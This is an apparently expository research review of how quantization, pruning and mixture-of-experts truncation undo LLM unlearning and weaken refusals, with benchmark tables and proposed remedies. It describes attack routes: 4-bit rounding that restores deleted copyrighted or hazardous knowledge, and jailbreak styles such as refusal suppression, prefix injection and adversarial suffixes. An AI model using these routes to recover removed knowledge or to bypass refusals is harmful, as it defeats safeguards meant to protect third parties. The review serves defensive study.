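Developers sometimes need to remove something a finished model has learned. The model may reproduce passages from a copyrighted novel, reveal a private person's contact details, or contain enough biology and chemistry to help somebody build a weapon. European data protection law also gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Retraining the model without the text in question would remove the knowledge, but this is too expensive for a large model. Developers therefore use unlearning, a short round of further training that should leave the model behaving as if it had never been trained on the text. They usually test the result at full precision, which here means 16 bits per weight. Rounding an unlearned model to 4 bits can bring back much of the deleted knowledge.

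### Why unlearning moves the weights so little

An unlearning method needs two collections of text: a forget set, with the material to delete, and a retain set, with material the model should keep. Training then looks for weights θ that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term is large while the model still reproduces the forget set, the second is large when the model does badly on the retain set, and α sets the balance between them. For the first term, gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, making the forget set less and less probable. It has no built-in stopping point and can ruin the model. Negative preference optimization (NPO) also makes the forget set less probable, but its updates shrink once the text is much less probable than it was under the starting model. The retain term is either ordinary training on the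 retain set ("retain training" below) or a penalty for drifting from the probabilities the model gave before unlearning ("drift penalty").

The retain term keeps the weights close to their starting values, and so does a low learning rate, because each training step moves them less. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that three popular unlearning benchmarks use peak learning rates between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵, while Meta trained Llama 3 8B with a peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴.

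### How rounding erases a small change

The simplest form of quantization gives a block of weights one step size Δ and moves each weight w to the nearest multiple of it:

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where N is the number of bits. If the largest weight in the block is 0.8, the 4-bit step is 0.8/8 = 0.1. Suppose unlearning has moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.34. The old weight is 3.2 steps from zero and the new one is 3.4, so both become 0.3 and the change vanishes. At 8 bits the step is 0.8/128 = 0.00625. The old weight becomes 0.31875 and the new one 0.3375, so the two stay distinct.

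A small change to a weight can survive 4-bit rounding if the weight lies near a rounding boundary. With a step of 0.1, for example, moving from 0.34 to 0.36 would change the stored value from 0.3 to 0.4. Tiny changes rarely cross a boundary. *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) measured the changes in a Llama-2 7B model that had unlearned a set of news articles. The average weight had moved by 0.00003, and 83% of the weights had not moved at all. With a 4-bit step of 0.268, computed from the range of weights in the whole model, practically every weight rounded to the same value it would have had without unlearning. With a separate step for each table of weights, 99.94% did.

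### What came back

Zhang and colleagues were the first to study this failure in detail. They used MUSE, a benchmark with two forget sets, BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. Its makers had trained a 7-billion-weight model on each forget set together with related retain texts, and a comparison model on the retain texts only, to show how a model behaves without having seen the forget set. Zhang and colleagues applied gradient ascent and NPO, each alone and with either kind of retain term, and then rounded the results to 8 and 4 bits. They gave each model the opening of a passage from the forget set and scored its continuation from 0 to 100 by how much it overlapped with the real text. They also asked questions about the forget set and the retain set.

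The four methods with a retain term left an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision, and 83% after 4-bit rounding. These are the results for the novels:

| Model | Recall of the novels, full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits | Answers about the retain set, full precision → 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | 66.9 → 50.5 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
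| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 | 44.2 → 51.9 |
| Gradient ascent + drift penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 33.7 → 51.3 |
| NPO + retain training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 | 58.6 → 53.2 |
| NPO + drift penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 | 35.1 → 50.4 |

The comparison model scored 14.3 on recall because any plausible continuation shares some words with the real one, so a score of 13 already counts as forgetting. Gradient ascent alone still scored zero at 4 bits, but only because it had left the model unable to answer questions about anything.

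The last column is the best evidence that rounding undoes the edit. Unlearning had damaged the models' knowledge of the retain set, and rounding removed this damage together with the forgetting. After rounding, the models from all four methods with a retain term scored between 50.4 and 53.2, close to the 50.5 of the rounded model that had never unlearned anything.

AWQ and GPTQ did no better than simple rounding on the news articles. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the sample text that guides both methods, which is general and unrelated to the forget set. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) describes quantization as one of the easiest attacks on unlearning, since it requires no special prompts, no further training on the deleted material and no access to the developer's training process.

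### How far later work confirms it

*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that unlearned models kept about 13% of their knowledge of the news articles at full precision and 54% after 4-bit rounding. The scores of its unlearned models are identical to those Zhang and colleagues published, so it isn't independent confirmation. The 54% matches the average recall of the four methods with a retain term, divided by the recall of the unrounded model before unlearning. But 4-bit rounding alone cuts that model's recall from 58.4 to 34.2, or 59% of its previous level. The rounded unlearned models therefore recalled nearly as much as a 4-bit copy of the model before unlearning, so the result is no milder than Zhang and colleagues'.

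Mishra and Mehreen reran one of the methods, gradient ascent with retain training. Rounding the unlearned model to 4 bits raised its recall of the news articles from 0 to 24.4, compared with 36.2 for the 4-bit model without unlearning.

The main counterevidence comes from *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), which tested six existing unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-8B, mostly with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking. The largest rise in accuracy after 4-bit rounding was 5.0 points on Llama and 13.3 on Qwen, and many methods showed none. The paper attributes even these rises to rounding, and calculates that unlearning changed the models' weights by 47 to 828 times less than the narrowest gap between values in its 4-bit format. But if the changes were that small, rounding should have restored almost all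 the deleted knowledge. One method had cut Llama's accuracy on the biology questions from 76.3% to 25.0%, the level of guessing, and it stayed at exactly 25.0% after rounding.

The difference may come from how the models acquired the knowledge. The models in MUSE learned the forget set in a late round of training, shortly before unlearning it, while Sadhu and colleagues removed knowledge that ordinary chat models already had. Zhang and colleagues also tested the removal of existing knowledge, using questions about famous people. Gradient ascent cut the score from 76.4 to 27.6, and rounding raised it to 49.3, a smaller recovery than for the novels but still large. With NPO, rounding raised the score only from 36.1 to 42.7.

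Wang and colleagues also offer another explanation, that unlearning leaves the model in a narrow valley of the forget loss, and any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding pushes it out. When they shifted an unlearned model's weights in random directions, the forget loss rose steeply in every direction, while the retain loss changed much less. This could explain why the knowledge returns, but not why the lost ability returns with it. Shuffling the rounding errors, as Kaya did for refusals, could distinguish the two explanations, because if the valley explanation is right, shuffled errors should also bring the knowledge back.

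Lost weight changes can't fully explain why the knowledge returns either. Mishra and Mehreen found that about 99% of weights also return to their old values at 8 bits, yet Zhang's 8-bit copies forgot almost as well as the full-precision models. This may be because a weight that crosses a rounding boundary moves by a whole step, much further than unlearning moved it, so a few crossings can preserve much of the change.

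### Remedies and what they cost

Most remedies make larger changes to fewer weights, because large changes everywhere would ruin the model. In a method called SURE, Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate to 10⁻⁴, ten times the usual value, and updated only the parts of the network whose weights most affect the forget loss. Without this selection, a large learning rate reduced one model's score on the retain set from 49.4 to zero.

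Wang and colleagues look for weights to which the forget loss is sensitive and the retain loss is not. They disturb about 0.1% of the weights during training in the way that later rounding will, so that the forgetting has to work despite the disturbance. They also train only the layers that matter most for forgetting and freeze the rest. Their results for the news articles allow a direct comparison with SURE, here for gradient ascent with a drift penalty:

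| Model, rounded to 4 bits | Recall of the articles | Answers about the articles | Answers about the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 34.2 | 54.4 | 48.2 |
| Never trained on the articles | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 |
| Unlearned, no remedy | 33.8 | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| Unlearned with SURE | 19.3 | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| Unlearned with Wang's method | 22.2 | 33.0 | 38.9 |

Both remedies reduce knowledge of the articles to about the level of a model never trained on them. SURE lowers the retain-set score by 13 points and Wang's method lowers it by 7. Part of this loss comes from unlearning itself, since the model without a remedy had scored only 23.1 on the retain set before rounding restored the score.

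Questions about the retain set test only some of a model's abilities. SURE lowered the score of one model that had unlearned the news articles from 44.4 to 35.1 on a broad test of general knowledge. In a model that had unlearned the novels, the general-knowledge score held up, but SURE lowered the score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2 and on trivia questions from 6.7 to zero. Zhang and colleagues warn that SURE is very sensitive to its settings.

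Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, freeze the model's weights and train a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. For each table of weights, the adapter holds two narrow tables whose product is the change to those weights. The change can affect every weight, but training adjusts far fewer numbers, which limits the harm to other abilities. The researchers could therefore use learning rates of 10⁻⁴ and above, and they add the finished change to the weights before rounding the model. Compared with ordinary unlearning at 4 bits, the best result on the retain set, which measures knowledge the model should keep, rose from 50.17 to 58.10 for the novels, and one result for the news articles rose from 40.06 to 44.82. The benchmark doesn't test broader abilities, so it would miss any harm to them.

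Sadhu and colleagues set a minimum size for each weight change. Their method, MANSU, traces which MLP layers contribute most to the model's answers about the forget set and selects the top ten. Within those layers, it does not update the weights that matter most for retained knowledge, which leaves about 3.2% of all weights to update. After training, it enlarges any change smaller than the narrowest gap between values in the 4-bit format to the size of that gap. On Llama, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 76.3% to 43.0% at full precision and to 39.0% at 4 bits, so rounding deepened the forgetting slightly. Without the minimum size, the method removed less knowledge, and rounding lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points instead of 4.0.

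MANSU reduced general knowledge accuracy only slightly, from 60.3% to 57.3%. It did much more damage to neighbouring knowledge, with accuracy on the WMDP questions that the model was supposed to keep falling from 76.3% to 52.3%. The forgetting was also incomplete, since Qwen still answered 58.1% of the biology questions correctly at 4 bits, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Sadhu and colleagues present the forgetting as guaranteed to survive rounding, but their 4-bit format spaces its 16 values unevenly, so a change as large as the narrowest gap may not move a weight to a new value where the gap is wider.

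Most of the forgetting also held in two other methods from 2026. According to *KUDA*, knowledge did not return consistently at 8 or 4 bits, including on WMDP, but the 4-bit models lost some general ability. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale* left recall of the news articles at 5.79 after rounding and recall of the novels at 0.87. Answers about the articles improved by 9.43 points to 28.80, still below the 35.35 of a model that never saw them. These figures measure only forgetting, not any loss of general ability.

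Mishra and Mehreen's own remedy, by contrast, doesn't work in their published results. It penalizes the unlearned model when its raw scores for the next token stay too close to the old model's, which they say preserves forgetting at 4 bits. But 4-bit recall on the news articles was 24.4 with plain unlearning and between 24.2 and 37.0 for the variants with the penalty.

### Does the same argument apply to refusal?

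Safety training, like unlearning, adjusts a model that already has its general abilities. If safety training changes the weights as little as unlearning does, 4-bit rounding should push a chat model back towards its base model. By this argument, 8-bit copies should keep their refusals and 4-bit copies should lose them.

The prediction for 8-bit rounding fits what Kadadekar and Kaya found. The prediction for 4-bit rounding fits most of Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds, but not most of the models that Prasad and Pal tested. Kaya's experiments with altered rounding errors test the idea more closely. If rounding undid safety training, the real errors would make a model less safe, and the same errors with their signs reversed would make it safer. Qwen2.5-3B leaned that way, but Llama-3.2-3B became stricter with the real errors, which a lost safety update cannot explain.

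A 4-bit copy still follows instructions, which the model learned in the same phase of training as refusal, so rounding can't erase everything this phase added. Safety training also doesn't need the tiny learning rates used for unlearning, so its changes to the weights are probably larger and more likely to survive rounding. Counting how many weights round to the same 4-bit value in a chat model and its base model would test this directly.

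The argument works better for a refusal added to a finished model. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to reply "I do not know the answer" to questions about certain famous people. Its score on direct questions fell from 76.4 to 25.7, then rose to 47.3 after 4-bit rounding. On questions designed to get around the refusal, its score fell from 77.7 to 34.2, then rose to 66.9. After this training, the model could still fill in blanks in sentences about these people nearly as well as before, so it had never lost the knowledge, and rounding removed much of the refusal.

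A similar edit survived when it was concentrated in one place. Sadhu and colleagues tested LUNAR, which changes a single table of weights to steer the model away from answering. Accuracy on the forget set rose by at most 1.7 points after rounding, though the method had only lowered it from 76.3% to 62.1% on Llama's biology questions. A developer who uses a light round of training to add a refusal to a released model should test it on the 4-bit builds that people will use. Making the change after quantization, as Chen and colleagues do in their repair method, avoids the problem only for builds that the developer makes, because anyone who downloads the 16-bit weights can round them again.

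## Models run with weights or experts removed

An operator can also make a model cheaper by deleting weights or, in a mixture-of-experts model, by skipping experts while the model runs. The effect of either method on refusal varies from model to model.

### How pruning software chooses what to delete

The most widely used pruning methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, both work from a small sample of text. *Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives the sample size as 128 texts for each method.

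Take a weight W_ij, which carries input signal j to output i. Wanda gives it the score

$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

where ‖X_j‖₂ is the overall strength of signal j across all the tokens in the sample. For each output, Wanda deletes the chosen share of weights with the lowest scores. Suppose one weight is 0.5 and its signal has a strength of 0.1, while another weight is 0.1 and its signal has a strength of 2. The scores are 0.05 and 0.2, so Wanda deletes the larger weight first.

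SparseGPT also considers whether the other signals could do the same work. Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues (2026), in *Debias-SparseGPT*, write its score as

$$\frac{W_{ij}^2}{\left[(XX^{\top}+\lambda I)^{-1}\right]_{jj}}$$

Here XXᵀ measures how strongly the signals in the sample vary together, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. A weight gets a low score when signal j is weak or when the other signals can largely reproduce it, because the denominator is then large. After deleting weights, SparseGPT adjusts the remaining ones so that the layer's output on the sample changes as little as possible. Wanda leaves them unchanged, which makes it faster. On Llama 3.1 8B, *UniComp* timed Wanda at 41 seconds and SparseGPT at just over four minutes.

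Both methods try to preserve the model's behavior on the sample, so a sample of web pages can give low scores to weights that matter mainly for refusals. Chhabra and Khalili (2025) tested how much the sample matters in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used Wanda to delete half the weights of Llama-2 7B Chat and Llama-3 8B, once with a sample of ordinary instructions and once with harmful requests that Llama-2 had refused and its refusals. Then they sent the models 100 other harmful requests, some with adversarial suffixes, strings of text that an attacker computes to break a model's refusal.

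With the suffixes, the original Llama-2 answered 9% of the requests, the copy pruned on ordinary instructions answered 24%, and the copy pruned on refusals answered 13%. For Llama-3 the figures were 1%, 13% and 4%. Without suffixes, the choice of sample made little difference. The benefit of pruning on refusals may be smaller in practice, because the sample of refusals and the test requests came from the same collection. Chhabra and Khalili also identified refusals by their stock phrases, and with 100 requests a gap of three points is three replies.

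They suggest that pruning does harm by moving the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues identified. In most of the pruned copies, the most effective direction came from a different layer or token than in the original, while in the quantized copies it stayed in place. But their Llama-3 results don't fit this account, because the direction stayed in place in the copy that lost more refusals and moved in the copy that lost fewer.

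A well-chosen sample can protect other abilities too. *UniComp* replaced the usual web text with mathematics and science questions. After SparseGPT deleted half the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, the model solved 55% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 36.9% when the sample was web text and 76.8% before pruning. Here, too, part of the sample came from the same collections as the test. Proskurina and colleagues gave SparseGPT a sample of sentence pairs that differ only in the group they mention, and changed its formula to preserve the difference between the two sentences. With a quarter of its weights deleted, Llama 3.1 8B declined to guess on 60.5% of questions that invite a stereotype, compared with 35.6% after ordinary SparseGPT and 30.1% before pruning.

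### Pruned models that refuse more

Pruning doesn't always weaken refusal, even with an ordinary calibration sample. In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) used Wanda to delete 10%, 20% or 30% of the attention weights of Llama-2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2, all with seven billion weights. They wrote 225 harmful tasks and put each into ten jailbreak prompts, one of which tells the model to play a forum user without morals.

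Hasan and colleagues found that Llama-2 Chat refused more jailbreak prompts as they deleted up to 20% of its attention weights. Its refusal rate rose by 8.5% on average across five categories of harm, but at 30% it refused less often than the original. Vicuna also refused more with up to 20% deleted, while Mistral, the least safe of the three to begin with, hardly changed. The study counted a useless attempt at the task as a successful jailbreak, so rambling answers from a damaged model don't explain the increase in refusals. Deleting 20% of the attention weights also had little effect on general ability, lowering Llama-2 Chat's score on a broad knowledge test from 48.3% to 47.5%.

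Hasan and colleagues explain the gain as regularization, in which a simpler model generalizes better to unusual inputs. They found that the pruned models attended less to the story around the harmful task and assigned lower probability to the artificial wording of jailbreaks. Wei and colleagues' results suggest a simpler explanation, that light pruning mostly removes weights that safety doesn't need and heavier pruning starts to remove the ones that refusals depend on.

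Two further tests in the same study give weaker support. Hasan and colleagues gave Llama-2 Chat 5,720 requests made from an older collection of harmful tasks and their jailbreak prompts. The original model refused 5,699, and the copy with 20% of its weights deleted refused 5,706. An automated search for adversarial suffixes, run on ten requests per model, succeeded 4 times on the original and 5, 4, 0 and 4 times on copies with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% deleted. They treat the zero as significant, but it is one of four comparisons on ten requests each, and the attack worked as often at 40% as on the original.

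Pruning also has mixed effects on the safety of models that take images as input. In *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining*, Li, Wang and Duan (2026) gave each model a prompt that reminded it to be safe, then tested it on three sets of jailbreaks. LLaVA-V1.6-Mistral-7B gave safe replies 78.0% of the time before pruning, 79.9% after Wanda deleted 20% of its weights, and 70.4% after Wanda deleted 50%. InstructBLIP's rate fell from 86.6% to 80.5% at 20%, then rose to 94.4% at 50%. Their proposed method keeps the weights whose signals grow most when the safety prompt is present. With 50% of weights deleted this way, LLaVA gave safe replies 83.5% of the time and InstructBLIP 96.5%.

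A heavily pruned model may give a high share of safe replies because its output has become incoherent. Xu, Gupta and colleagues pruned Llama-2 13B by deleting its smallest weights, and with 50% of the weights removed, its toxicity score dropped close to zero because its output was no longer proper English. Li and colleagues' judge only labels replies as safe or unsafe, so it would count nonsense as safe, which could account for some of InstructBLIP's gain.

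### Pruning next to quantization and distillation

*UniComp* compared the main compression methods on the same two models with the same tests. Its safety score combines how well a model resists jailbreaks, refuses requests for harmful help, and avoids refusing harmless ones. Its reasoning score combines results from three sets of difficult questions. In the table, 100 means the compressed copy did as well as the original.

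| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: safety | Llama 3.1 8B: reasoning | Qwen2.5 7B: safety | Qwen2.5 7B: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, half the weights | 100.7 | 40.2 | 76.7 | 79.2 |
| SparseGPT, half the weights | 100.9 | 47.5 | 78.3 | 76.5 |
| Wanda, 2 of every 4 weights | 95.7 | 30.7 | 89.3 | 50.5 |
| SparseGPT, 2 of every 4 weights | 99.1 | 29.9 | 92.3 | 46.8 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 98.0 | 87.4 | 93.1 | 95.4 |
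| GPTQ, 4 bits | 84.4 | 81.2 | 86.8 | 99.1 |
| SmoothQuant, 8 bits | 101.9 | 87.6 | 96.3 | 97.5 |
| Distillation into a cut-down copy | 84.2 to 86.4 | 47.0 to 61.4 | 71.9 | 57.3 |

Llama lost more than half its reasoning score but none of its safety score when half its weights were pruned with Wanda. Qwen, pruned the same way, lost just over a fifth of its reasoning score and almost a quarter of its safety score, so testing Wanda on Llama would not have predicted its effect on Qwen. Across all 17 pairs of method and model, the rank correlation between retained performance and retained safety was −0.04, which is practically zero. Truthfulness fell roughly in step with performance (0.73).

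In Qwen, deleting two of every four neighbouring weights harmed reasoning more than pruning without a fixed pattern did, but harmed safety less. Perhaps a model that reasons badly also gives less usable help with harmful requests, though the combined score can't show that. The score could also hide opposite changes, because a pruned copy that refuses fewer requests of every kind does better on harmless requests and worse on harmful ones, and the two changes offset each other. The distilled models were cut-down versions of the originals that were then trained on the originals' outputs. That training did not restore their original level of safety.

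### Why running fewer experts saves time

Deleting scattered weights often does little to reduce the memory or time a model needs to run. In *UniComp*, the pruned Llama took up the same 14.96 gigabytes as the original, because the file still stored every zero. It produced 42,337 tokens per second, compared with 41,498 for the original. Only removing two weights from every group of four, a pattern some graphics processors (GPUs) can exploit, gave a large speedup, to about 71,000 tokens per second. A mixture-of-experts model offers a more direct way to save time, because the software can skip whole experts.

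In each layer of such a model, a small network called the router gives every expert a score for the current token and selects the k experts with the highest scores. The layer's output is

$$y(x)=\sum_{i\in T_k(x)} w_i(x)\,f_i(x)$$

where T_k(x) is the set of selected experts, f_i(x) is the output of expert i and w_i(x) is the weight that the router gives it. Some models also have shared experts that process every token. Qwen1.5-MoE, for example, selects 4 of 60 experts and OLMoE selects 8 of 64. An operator can lower k to a smaller number k′ for every token, which people in the field call truncation. In vLLM and llama.cpp, two popular programs for running models, this takes one line of configuration. Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested twelve mixture-of-experts models and recommend starting with about two thirds of the selected experts. On average, they report, this kept 98.8% of the accuracy.

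The time saved comes from reading fewer weights from the processor's memory. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) measured where the time is spent. A GPU usually handles several requests together as a batch and produces one token for each per step. Each expert then processes only a few tokens per step, too few to keep the GPU's arithmetic units busy, so the speed depends on how many experts' weights the GPU must read. It has to read the weights of every expert selected for at least one request in the batch.

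When k is lowered from 4 to 3 in Qwen1.5-MoE, the GPU reads about 18 different experts per layer instead of 22 for a batch of eight requests, and generation becomes 15.8% faster. For a batch of 128, the gain is only 0.9%, because the requests together select nearly every expert and the GPU still reads 58.5 experts instead of 59.1. The gain for a single request is 7.4%, smaller than for eight because the experts take up only a third of the processor's time per step. In the six models that Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues timed, the gain peaked at batches of eight, where it ranged from 15% to 28%.

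### Refusal with two thirds of the experts

The same researchers tested whether truncation also changes refusals. In nine open models with 7 to 57 billion weights, they kept about two thirds of the selected experts, rounding up. They sent each model 472 harmful requests from two public collections, each in three forms. The first was the plain request, and the second put it inside a "refusal suppression" jailbreak, which forbids the model to apologise or add disclaimers. The third, "prefix injection", dictated the opening words of the reply.

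The researchers sent every request to both the original and the truncated model and compared the replies pair by pair, with the software always picking the most probable next token. Even then, a model's replies can vary between runs, because GPUs can add numbers in a different order when the batches differ. They therefore ran seven of the original models four more times with the requests in a different order. Up to 12.5% of the labels changed between runs, but the overall rate never moved by more than 2.75 points. A much larger shift is unlikely to be noise.

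Two models, Llama Guard 3 and a classifier from the makers of one of the collections, judged every reply. Two people also labelled 587 replies without knowing which version had produced them, and agreed on 97.3%. The table gives Llama Guard's results for the seven models in the main analysis.

| Model | Experts kept | Harmful requests the original answers under refusal suppression | Change with truncation (points) | Change on plain requests (points) |
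|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 of 4 | 46.6% | +18.4 | 0.0 |
| OLMoE | 6 of 8 | 24.2% | +9.5 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 4 of 6 | 43.6% | +6.6 | +3.4 |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 4 of 6 | 41.7% | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 4 | 6.6% | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 6 of 8 | 10.0% | −4.2 | 0.0 |
| Moonlight-16B | 4 of 6 | 86.9% | −5.3 | −4.9 |

Under refusal suppression, three models became significantly easier to misuse, while Qwen3-30B and Moonlight became significantly harder to misuse. Moonlight still answered more than four fifths of the harmful requests. In Qwen1.5-MoE, truncation turned 101 safe replies harmful and 14 harmful replies safe. When one of the 472 requests asked for help posting ten fake bad reviews of a rival bar, the original model refused and the truncated model gave instructions.

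The human labels confirm the result for Qwen1.5-MoE, but with a smaller increase. Clearly harmful replies rose by 13.6 points, or 17.0 points with partial answers included. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, clearly harmful replies rose by 2.5 points, which could be chance, so truncation seems mainly to have added partial answers.

None of the usual checks would have caught the lost refusals. Accuracy fell by at most 1.8 points on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and by at most 3.5 points on school mathematics problems. On a test of excessive caution, Qwen1.5-MoE wrongly refused 18.8% of harmless requests after truncation, down from 24.0%, which looks like an improvement. Lost accuracy doesn't explain the lost refusals. A 4-bit GPTQ build of Qwen1.5-MoE lost more accuracy than the truncated model, but under refusal suppression the share of harmful requests it answered was 8.5 points lower than the original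 model's.

A test with plain harmful requests would have shown no net change in Qwen1.5-MoE, because truncation changed the labels of 28 requests, 14 in each direction. Rerunning the original model changed only 9 labels. Prefix injection affected a different set of models. One was Ling-lite, which answered 6.8 percentage points more of the harmful requests with truncation, although refusal suppression had hardly changed it.

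The researchers chose their main tests only after running two models, including Qwen1.5-MoE, so they knew their largest result when they wrote the plan. To compensate, they ran a second experiment on 889 new harmful requests, fixing the analysis before generating any replies. Truncation raised harmful compliance under refusal suppression by 21.4 points on Qwen1.5-MoE, 10.3 on OLMoE and 5.8 on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, close to the first results.

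### Why the damage arises at the start of a reply

The model processes the whole prompt in one pass, and its output at the last prompt token determines the first token of the reply. Every later token depends on the prompt and the reply so far. Truncation could therefore weaken refusal while the model processes the prompt, when it chooses its opening words, or gradually over the rest of the reply.

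Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that, of the 101 replies that truncation turned harmful in Qwen1.5-MoE, 92 differed from the original model's reply at the first token. Replies whose label stayed the same diverged later.

They then switched models partway through each reply. When the truncated model processed the prompt and wrote the first token, and the original model wrote the rest, 91% of the rise in harmful compliance remained in Qwen1.5-MoE and 62% in OLMoE. When they did the reverse, using all experts for the prompt and first token and fewer for the rest, at most 0.9 points of the rise remained in any of the three affected models. Most of the damage therefore happens before the second token. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mainly changes a reply's first few tokens.

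Truncating the earlier tokens of the prompt caused nearly the whole rise in OLMoE and about 40% of it in Qwen1.5-MoE. Later tokens draw on the model's calculations for earlier ones, so an error early in the prompt affects the choice of the first word of the response.

Truncation moved the model's internal activity at the last token of the prompt along the refusal direction, towards the side where harmless requests lie. Moving it back removed 97% of the rise that came from the first token in Qwen1.5-MoE and 71% in OLMoE, while moving it in random directions did not. Forcing the same shift on the original models, with all their experts running, produced 100% and 75% of the rise. So the truncated model can still refuse, but the prompt registers as less harmful and the reply starts with an answer instead of a refusal.

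Part of the shift comes from how a model weights its experts. Suppose the router gives the four selected experts weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Dropping the last expert lowers the total from 0.65 to 0.60, so the experts together contribute less to the layer's output. Some models avoid this by rescaling the weights to a fixed total. All three models that lost refusals lack this rescaling. Two more models without it, DeepSeek-MoE-16B and Qwen2-57B, changed little with two thirds of their experts but became significantly easier to misuse with fewer. Of the four models that do rescale, only Qwen3-30B became significantly easier to misuse under refusal suppression, and only with 2 of its 8 experts, when its accuracy had collapsed.

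The researchers tested the two effects separately. When they kept every expert and only shrank the weights to the level left after truncation, harmful compliance rose in all three affected models. When they removed experts but restored the total weight, it rose only in Qwen1.5-MoE, so that model also depends on what the removed experts compute.

Two other ways of skipping experts support the idea that the last token of the prompt is critical. Top-p routing adds experts until their combined weight reaches a threshold, and threshold skipping drops experts whose weight is small compared with the highest one. Both were set to keep about as many experts per generated token as truncation does. In Qwen1.5-MoE, top-p kept only 2.4 experts on average at the last token of the prompt, and harmful compliance rose by 30.1 points. Threshold skipping kept 3.4 there, and harmful compliance did not rise.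 The same contrast appeared in OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, though top-p also reduced accuracy more than threshold skipping did in all three models.

### Running all the experts for the opening

The remedy, SafeStart, therefore runs all the selected experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the reply, and fewer experts after that. Inside vLLM, a small program marks every later token and replaces its lowest-ranked experts with an empty placeholder that has a weight of zero, so the GPU doesn't read the replaced experts' weights. In the speed tests, Qwen1.5-MoE still generated 95.6% of its tokens with fewer experts.

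| Model | Change in harmful compliance, truncation (points) | Same, with SafeStart | Speed gain at batches of 8, truncation | Same, with SafeStart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | +18.4 | −0.6 | 15.8% | 15.9% |
| OLMoE | +9.5 | +1.3 | 16.0% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +6.6 | +0.6 | 27.4% | 23.4% |

On the 889 new requests, SafeStart left rises in harmful compliance of 0.6 points in Qwen1.5-MoE, 0.8 in OLMoE and 2.6 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, none significantly different from zero. However, the rise in DeepSeek-V2-Lite is nearly half of what truncation had caused, and the researchers could not rule out a rise of more than 3 points, the limit they had set in advance.

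Truncating to about half the experts raised harmful compliance by 22.3 points in Qwen1.5-MoE, 13.4 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 36.0 in OLMoE. With SafeStart, the increase was at most 0.6 points, and the models still generated text 38% to 44% faster than the originals in batches of eight. An operator who protects the opening can therefore remove more experts afterwards and get a faster and safer model than one truncated to two thirds throughout. With half the experts, SafeStart also raised scores on mathematics problems by 3.6 to 3.9 points compared with truncation alone.

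Protecting one token of the reply removed the rise in harmful compliance on the 472 original requests. On the new requests, protecting one token removed 81% of the rise and protecting eight removed 90%. With 32 protected tokens, the models kept only 77% to 82% of the speed gain. With SafeStart, truncation no longer saves time on the prompt, so the wait before the first word is as long as in the original model.

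The savings are smaller when requests arrive at random, as they do in a real service. At one to four requests per second, SafeStart kept 60% to 65% of the time per token that truncation saves on Qwen1.5-MoE. Part of the gap arises because truncated models write shorter answers to the mathematics questions in this test, so fewer requests run at once. With replies of equal length, SafeStart kept 72% to 83%. Truncation saves almost nothing at large batches, so the software can also switch it off whenever more than a set number of requests run together.

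SafeStart protects the opening that the model chooses, but a prompt can delay the decision to refuse until later in the response. Under prefix injection, which dictates the opening words, Ling-lite answered 12.5 points more harmful requests than the original model with SafeStart and 6.8 points more with plain truncation. A jailbreak that hides the harmful request among unrelated tasks raised harmful compliance in Qwen1.5-MoE by 5.1 points with SafeStart and left it unchanged with truncation alone. In DeepSeek-MoE-16B, the rise in harmful compliance does not come from the first token, though SafeStart still removed the rise under refusal suppression. The study tested only single-message conversations and did not try to design an attack against SafeStart itself.

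Two methods from other groups, neither used in designing SafeStart, show the same pattern. LExI sets a fixed number of experts for each layer. Under refusal suppression, on a separate set of 448 requests, it raised the share that OLMoE answered from 15.6% to 46.4%, and SafeStart lowered it to 18.5%. ACE skips an expert when two estimates both predict that it contributes little. Skipping about half the experts raised the share of requests that Qwen1.5-MoE answered from 36.4% to 57.4%, and SafeStart lowered it to 35.9%. The researchers had to rebuild LExI from its description and adapt ACE to models it does not officially support, so the effect sizes may differ from those the methods' developers would get.

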